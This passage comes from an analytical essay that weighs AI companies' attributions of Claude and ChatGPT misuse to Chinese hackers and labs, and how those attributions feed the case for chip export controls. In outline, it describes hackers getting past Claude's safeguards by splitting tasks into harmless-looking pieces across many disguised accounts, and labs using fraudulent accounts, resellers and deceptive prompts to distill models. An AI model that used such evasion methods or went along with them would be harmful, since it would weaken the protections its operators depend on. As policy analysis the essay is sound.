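The Grugq, a well-known pseudonymous security researcher, raised a different doubt. He asked, if China was doing so well in AI, "how come their threat actors have to use Anthropic?"

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also found the hackers' choice of Claude odd. She told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers had their own private models and that a big American company was likely to catch them, so in their place she would have built something in-house. She concluded that they wanted to be seen, perhaps to show Washington what they could do.

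That theory is hard to reconcile with the hackers' efforts to hide. According to Graham, they spread the work over many accounts, split it into harmless-looking pieces and disguised their connections. They may simply have thought Claude was worth the risk of losing some accounts.

Graham answered that the hackers chose an American model because it was the best available, which he credited to US limits on China's access to chips. The model's quality could plausibly explain their choice even if the chip limits don't explain its quality. OpenAI had reported as early as February 2024 that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state were using ChatGPT, so the behavior was not new.

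Anthropic also sees only the hackers who use Claude. If nine out of ten Chinese teams used Chinese models, the company would still find the tenth and write about it. The Grugq's question is therefore a better objection to the idea that all Chinese hackers depend on American AI than to the attribution of this campaign.

### LeCun's charge of regulatory capture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked Anthropic's motives. Replying to Senator Chris Murphy about the incident, he said Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped for a company's own benefit. He accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence".

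LeCun thought that Anthropic wanted to get rid of free competitors to Claude. He had an interest of his own, because Meta made such models. His charge is not about export controls, and it would be the same whatever country the hackers came from.

In its November report, Anthropic recommended that security teams try using AI for defense, that companies share threat information, and that developers improve their safeguards. It didn't ask for limits on open models or chips. Someone who wants to restrict open models could still cite the case, since Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts, which the maker of a downloaded model could not have done. But that argument is about what to do after such an attack, and has no bearing on whether this one happened or who was behind it. In the remarks that The Stack quoted, LeCun didn't dispute any specific fact about the campaign.

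### Denials and official repetition

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its reply to a Bloomberg reporter's question about the accusation in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*. Lin said he wasn't familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, told Fox Business that the attribution was "unfounded speculation".

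These denials carry little weight, because Beijing would have issued them whether or not it was responsible. But Lin also complained that there was no evidence, and Anthropic's report did not include any evidence for blaming China.

Fox Business reported that month that independent agencies had not yet confirmed the attribution. Some experts accepted Anthropic's account of the attack but were mostly interested in the automation. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, told the New York Times that the campaign showed how hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the attacker as Chinese.

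American politicians soon repeated the attribution as settled. In a letter inviting Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) relied on the company's report for its account of the campaign. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said that the Chinese government had launched an AI-powered attack "against our country", although Graham had described the targets in his written statement as "foreign governments and global companies". Officials who repeat a company's finding don't add evidence for it unless they have checked it against other sources.

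### A phishing case that outsiders could match

A month before Anthropic's report, OpenAI published a Chinese hacking case with much better outside support. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that hackers used to help develop malicious software and to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

OpenAI connected these accounts to a group that two security firms were already tracking, Volexity as UTA0388 and Proofpoint as UNK_DROPPITCH. At least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Some of the code the hackers worked on resembled malware that both firms had described.

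Volexity, which could see the phishing campaigns but not the prompts, had also judged with "a high degree of confidence" that the group was using AI language models. It cited the campaigns' speed and variety, and nonsensical choices that a person would have been unlikely to make. The Stack noted that Volexity published indicators of compromise with its report. Like Anthropic, OpenAI shared its own indicators only with industry partners, but readers could use the public record on the group to start checking OpenAI's account.

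The match shows that the people behind the ChatGPT accounts were probably also behind the phishing. It doesn't prove that the Chinese state employed them. OpenAI wrote only that the activity had "hallmarks consistent with" work for Chinese intelligence, citing the use of Chinese and the choice of targets, which included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American think tanks and groups critical of the Communist Party. Fewer countries besides China would have a reason to spy on all of these targets than on the broader set in Anthropic's report, which included banks, technology companies and chemical manufacturers.

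Anthropic gave readers a similar starting point in September 2026, in a report on Russian espionage. It wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. It also named their malware, included a section on indicators of compromise and pointed to a Microsoft report on one of their methods. So Anthropic does not object in principle to publishing such details about spies. It gave more support for blaming Russia than it had for blaming China, which critics might find suspicious, but the Russia report came ten months later, and Anthropic may have learned from complaints about the China report.

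### How much the motive should count

An example with invented numbers shows how much a company's motive should lower a reader's trust. Suppose a company's investigators consider 200 attributions to the Chinese state, half of them true. The company publishes 80 percent of the true ones and, because it checks them carefully, only 10 percent of the false ones. Of the 90 attributions it publishes, 80 are true and 10 are false, so a reader can be 89 percent sure that any one of them is true.

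Now suppose the company becomes less careful because it benefits from blaming China, and publishes 40 percent of the false attributions. The public then sees 80 true attributions and 40 false ones, so a reader can be only 67 percent sure that a published one is true. That is a big loss of trust, but still better than the 50 percent the reader started with. The reader would learn nothing from publication only if the company published the same share of false attributions as of true ones.

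Evidence that outsiders can check makes up for the loss. Suppose outsiders find a match with a known state group for 60 percent of the true attributions and, by coincidence or error, for 15 percent of the false ones. Of the 120 published attributions, 48 true ones and 6 false ones would have a match. A reader who looks only at those can again be 89 percent sure that an attribution is true, even though the company is as biased as before.

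Nobody knows the real percentages for Anthropic or OpenAI, and some of their incentives favor caution. Admitting that hackers used Claude to break into government agencies is embarrassing for Anthropic, so the company has little reason to invent such an attack. But embarrassment is less of a safeguard against naming the wrong culprit, because being fooled by a foreign intelligence service looks better than being fooled by an amateur.

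In OpenAI's phishing case, readers can look up what Volexity and Proofpoint found. For GTG-1002, they have to take Anthropic's word that the group overlaps with earlier state hackers, so Anthropic's motive remains a reason for doubt. The doubt is greatest for the claim of state sponsorship, which depends heavily on the undisclosed overlap. The hackers' working hours and holidays give some further support to the claim that they worked from China, though Anthropic hasn't published the logs for those either.

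## How findings are used to argue for export controls

Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, cited the GTG-1002 campaign in the Senate on 2 December 2025, 19 days after Anthropic disclosed it. His written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), is mostly about hardware. In it, he called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States.

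Chhabra asked the government to keep advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, out of China and to work with allies to tighten controls on chip-making equipment. He also asked it to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power or using frontier models remotely, and to promote shared standards for trusted AI. He mentioned the hacking campaign only after these requests, in a part about national security, where he wrote that "the answer is better AI for defense". He then called the attack a "harbinger" of the advantages China would gain if its AI matched America's.

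### A hack carried out with an American model

Because the hackers used Claude, they needed no advanced chips of their own, and could have run the same campaign if China had none.

The attack is more relevant to Chhabra's request for limits on access to American models. But Anthropic already refused to serve users in China, and the hackers gained access by disguising themselves. A law against such access would also bind Anthropic's competitors, but it would still rely on the companies to detect disguised users.

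Chip limits could help more indirectly. The GTG-1002 attack suggests that capable models are useful to hackers, and Anthropic couldn't close the accounts of hackers who used an equally good Chinese model. If a chip shortage keeps Chinese models behind, hackers won't have that option. But the case supports only the claim that capable models are useful to hackers. It offers no evidence on whether chip controls hold China back or for how long, which is where Amodei disagrees with Brookings and Ding.

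### The accusations of distillation

Distillation is more closely connected to chips, because Chinese companies use it to build their own models. Chhabra had already mentioned it in December, writing that Chinese labs "freeload off of" American ones. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of the H200 to China, which he had asked it not to do. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese labs of distilling their models.

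Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that on 12 February OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on the CCP a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. A Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026) added that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defenses, and that it had begun raising the issue privately soon after R1 came out. OpenAI's complaint therefore predated the H200 decision by about a year.

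OpenAI titled the memo "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", putting a phrase from its lobbying at the top of a document that makes an accusation of misuse. Yusuf Mahmood repeated the accusation to the committee in April, when he cited the memo in his testimony.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

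Anthropic attributed each campaign to a specific company "with high confidence". It cited IP addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same actors. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

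These are better reasons than Anthropic had published for GTG-1002, and the accusation is more modest because it is against companies, not the Chinese state. Outsiders still can't check it. Anthropic said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake", but it only described the evidence, and the one prompt it printed was an approximation. It also wrote that the labs bought access from resellers, who mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said the labs' requests stood out by their volume and repetitiveness, but it didn't explain how it had counted them.

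In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) judged that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She noted that Google had also reported such campaigns. Three companies with separate records are less likely to be wrong than one, although all three compete with the labs they accuse.

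### The step from distillation to chips

Anthropic used the post to argue that distillation attacks "reinforce the rationale for export controls". Its argument has five steps:

1. Chinese labs extracted capabilities from Claude on a large scale.
2. Their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.
3. Their progress is therefore not a sign that innovation has defeated the chip controls.
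4. Extraction on this scale requires advanced chips.
5. Restricting chips therefore limits both ordinary training and distillation.

Anthropic's post is mostly about the extraction. The company offered no measurement to support the claim that Chinese progress depends on extraction. Anthropic counted requests, which doesn't show how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

If Anthropic is right that Chinese labs depend on distilling Claude, it has answered the objection that their progress shows chip controls are failing, but it still needs separate evidence that the controls work. Otherwise it could credit the controls whenever Chinese labs fall behind and blame distillation whenever they catch up. A fair test would need an estimate of how good the Chinese models would have been without Claude.

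The claim that extraction requires advanced chips is only partly true. When a Chinese lab sends Claude a question, chips in an American company's data center produce the answer. The lab needs its own chips later, to train a model on the answers. In December, Chhabra had written nearly the opposite, that Chinese labs use distillation to "compensate for their deficit in compute". If he is right, tighter chip limits would give the labs more reason to distill, even if the limits also left them less able to use what they collected.

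Anthropic had also explained Chinese progress differently in January 2025, when Amodei attributed DeepSeek's low costs to an industry-wide trend and took no position on distillation. Anthropic may have changed its mind after studying its own records, and by 2026 it was explaining different Chinese models. But it drew the same conclusion about chips from both explanations, so its support for export controls doesn't seem to depend on either.

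### How much distillation helps

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, gave the most detailed reply on the day of Anthropic's post. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he pointed out that Anthropic had listed DeepSeek first although it accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges. He thought Anthropic chose that order because DeepSeek is the Chinese lab that Americans have heard of. In his view, 150,000 exchanges would have barely affected DeepSeek's next model and were probably the work of a small team.

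For MiniMax and Moonshot, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (fragments of words) per exchange. The two labs would then have collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of the total for the three labs. His own team had used a set of 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model, so he accepted that the two labs' data could meaningfully improve a model. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected fewer than four billion.

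Lambert warned against judging the benefit only by the quantity of answers a lab collects, since training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns mostly from its own attempts. A lab can't get those attempts from Claude and has to use its own computing power to generate them.

Lambert also saw access to models as a substitute for chips. A lab with more money than chips can pay for answers from an American model, which is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors and setting them up. This weakens Anthropic's claim that extraction requires chips, but it supports the broader view that Chinese labs are short of them. Lambert called Anthropic's concern "very fair" and thought restricting chip sales would have a much greater effect than trying to stop distillation. He disagreed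 with Anthropic about the importance of distillation, which he didn't consider crucial to the Chinese labs' success.

In April, Toner similarly told senators that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and that those developers are "genuinely innovative". To counter distillation, she favored measures such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, which also help against other threats. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they commit to new restrictions.

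Lambert objected to the word as well. He argued in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the real offense was abusing the companies' services with false identities and tricks to extract a model's hidden reasoning. Distillation itself is standard practice. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly". Lambert wrote that most startups and smaller research groups had very likely done it too, and that companies had rarely enforced their rules against it.

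Anthropic's post is relevant to the charge that the companies pick out Chinese cases, because it names only Chinese labs, although training on a model's answers without permission is also common in America. The Chinese labs' use of thousands of fraudulent accounts is a good reason to treat their cases as worse, but Anthropic doesn't report how many American companies train on Claude's answers without permission. Lambert feared that the campaign against distillation would lead to regulatory capture and an effective ban on Chinese open-weight models, which American academics and small companies rely on.

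### The charge of hypocrisy

Other critics think Anthropic is in no position to complain. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that they saw the company as an awkward messenger after it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point about Anthropic training its models on internet data without asking permission. OpenAI is open to the same criticism because it told the White House in 2025 that American developers need to use copyrighted works under fair use.

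The comparison makes it harder for either company to describe unauthorized training as theft. But it isn't evidence that the Chinese labs are innocent, and it has no bearing on whether chip controls would slow them down.

### The case against Alibaba

In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using fake accounts to distill Claude and again asked for controls on hardware. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, urged Congress to penalize China through "export controls on advanced American compute", as Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reported. Kevin Wolf, who used to run export controls at the Commerce Department, explained why existing rules didn't cover the alleged offense: "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model". (An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses Claude.)

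Heck was asking for a punishment, which can deter even if it has little to do with the offense. If Alibaba expected to lose access to chips whenever it distilled Claude, it might stop. But that would be a reason to make chip sales conditional on good behavior, while Anthropic wants to restrict them whatever Alibaba does.

Wolf thought the accusation might help the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then stuck in committee that would extend export controls to technology that foreigners use through the cloud. The bill comes closer to addressing the problem and to meeting Chhabra's request about remote access, but someone would still have to find out who is behind an account.

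### Whether Washington has its own evidence

Anthropic can reply that it has never hidden its policy interest. It wrote in the February post that it had "consistently supported export controls", so readers knew to allow for that interest. It can also point out that the government agrees with it. By April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House was making the same accusation, and in September three security agencies issued a much more detailed one.

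In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named in February. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, a stronger claim than Anthropic's "in significant part".

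Some of the details go beyond what Anthropic had published in February. For example, the agencies wrote that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. They may have learned this from their own intelligence, or Anthropic may have found it in its records and passed it on. In their account of DeepSeek, the agencies cite only the company's technical report, for its published training costs. They don't say where the rest of the account came from.

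That account also gets dates wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but both releases still fall outside the period they gave.

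They also wrote that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come too late to affect K3 (*How distillation is used today*). Anthropic had also taken Fable 5 offline for nearly three of the five weeks before K3's release. Both accounts could be partly right if Moonshot collected the data but it did little to improve K3.

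The agencies' three immediate recommendations to American AI companies were to detect suspicious use, subtly alter answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence. Chip policy isn't these agencies' job, so they wouldn't be expected to recommend export controls. But their advice shows that someone can accept the whole accusation and respond without restricting chips.

In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had gathered new evidence, including documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, but they had asked these companies about their use of Chinese models. For evidence of distillation, the committees could draw on classified briefings, conversations with frontier AI developers and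 the September advisory. The briefings may have contained independent evidence, but the public can't tell, and the information in the other two sources may all come from the AI developers.

The Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, found evidence that doesn't come from American AI companies. It studied published Chinese research and found papers on distilling American models and on avoiding detection, many by people affiliated with the military, the defense industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These papers make the accusations more believable, but they don't show what MiniMax or Moonshot did or how much it helped them.

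In July, after the US accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all. The ministry also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

Supporters of government action say that Anthropic's motives don't matter much. Just Security argued that the government has its own interest in keeping extracted capabilities away from the Chinese military. The think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out that a Chinese military unit for psychological warfare against Taiwan had worked with a firm on a system powered by DeepSeek. This is a good reason to act against distillation only if distillation contributes much to such systems, and Anthropic didn't provide a measurement of that contribution.

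### What the warnings cost Anthropic

Anthropic also defends itself by pointing to the business it has given up. Chhabra told senators that Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest". In the same statement, he asked Congress to consider similar restrictions for the whole AI sector. Anthropic's sacrifice was real, but if Congress imposed those restrictions, its competitors would lose the same customers and Anthropic would no longer be at a disadvantage for turning them away.

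Accusing Chinese labs of copying Claude also has a downside for Anthropic, because investors learn that competitors can copy Claude. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told Osmonbekov that the Alibaba case could make Anthropic look strategically important or make its future profits look doubtful. He expected the second effect to be stronger. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so if it had cared only about its share price, it might have kept quiet.

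Warnings can also lead the government to act against the company that gives them. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) suggested that the ban might vindicate China's push for technological self-sufficiency.

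Some technologists blamed Anthropic's own rhetoric. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) carried a Financial Times analysis of public statements by Anthropic and Amodei. In 2026, about five in every 1,000 words in those statements concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The ban is poor evidence about the reports on China, however. The critics were thinking mainly of Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of Mythos, and the immediate cause of the ban was a security vulnerability whose seriousness Anthropic disputed. Anthropic also couldn't have expected the ban when it accused the Chinese labs in February. The episode does show that a company can't control how officials use its warnings. Chhabra had asked for limits on Chinese companies' access to American models, and six months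 later the government cut off users in allied countries too.

### How Chinese commentators see it

Many Chinese commentators treated the distillation post as lobbying. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* found that several outlets called it "thief crying thief". The technology outlet 36Kr noted that Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude, and argued that the company had timed the post to win that dispute by invoking the Chinese threat. The Pentagon summoned Anthropic on the day the post came out. If Anthropic hoped to win favor, it failed. President Trump barred the company from federal contracts a few days later.

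Anthropic's policy paper in May met the same suspicion. Tang and Hu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, that the company was protecting its commercial interests. Anthropic's timing does look deliberate. The Decoder pointed out that the company released the paper during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. But timing a policy paper this way is ordinary lobbying, and it doesn't show that Anthropic distorted a finding.

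The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* examined Chinese commentary on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Many commentators enjoyed the irony that a leading promoter of the "China AI threat narrative" now faced national security restrictions itself. Several argued that companies like Anthropic strengthen the state's claim to control their technology when they present it as vital to national security to show their importance. The Atlantic Council noted that Beijing benefits from making American AI policy look chaotic, but thought the commentators had found a real contradiction.

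A column on the Chinese news site Guancha, which ChinaTalk translated, gave a less cynical explanation. It said that Amodei fears powerful AI in anyone's hands, and that this was why Anthropic both accused the Chinese labs and refused to give the American military unlimited use of Claude. Anthropic lost its federal contracts over that refusal, which is hard to explain if it talks about national security only to win government business.
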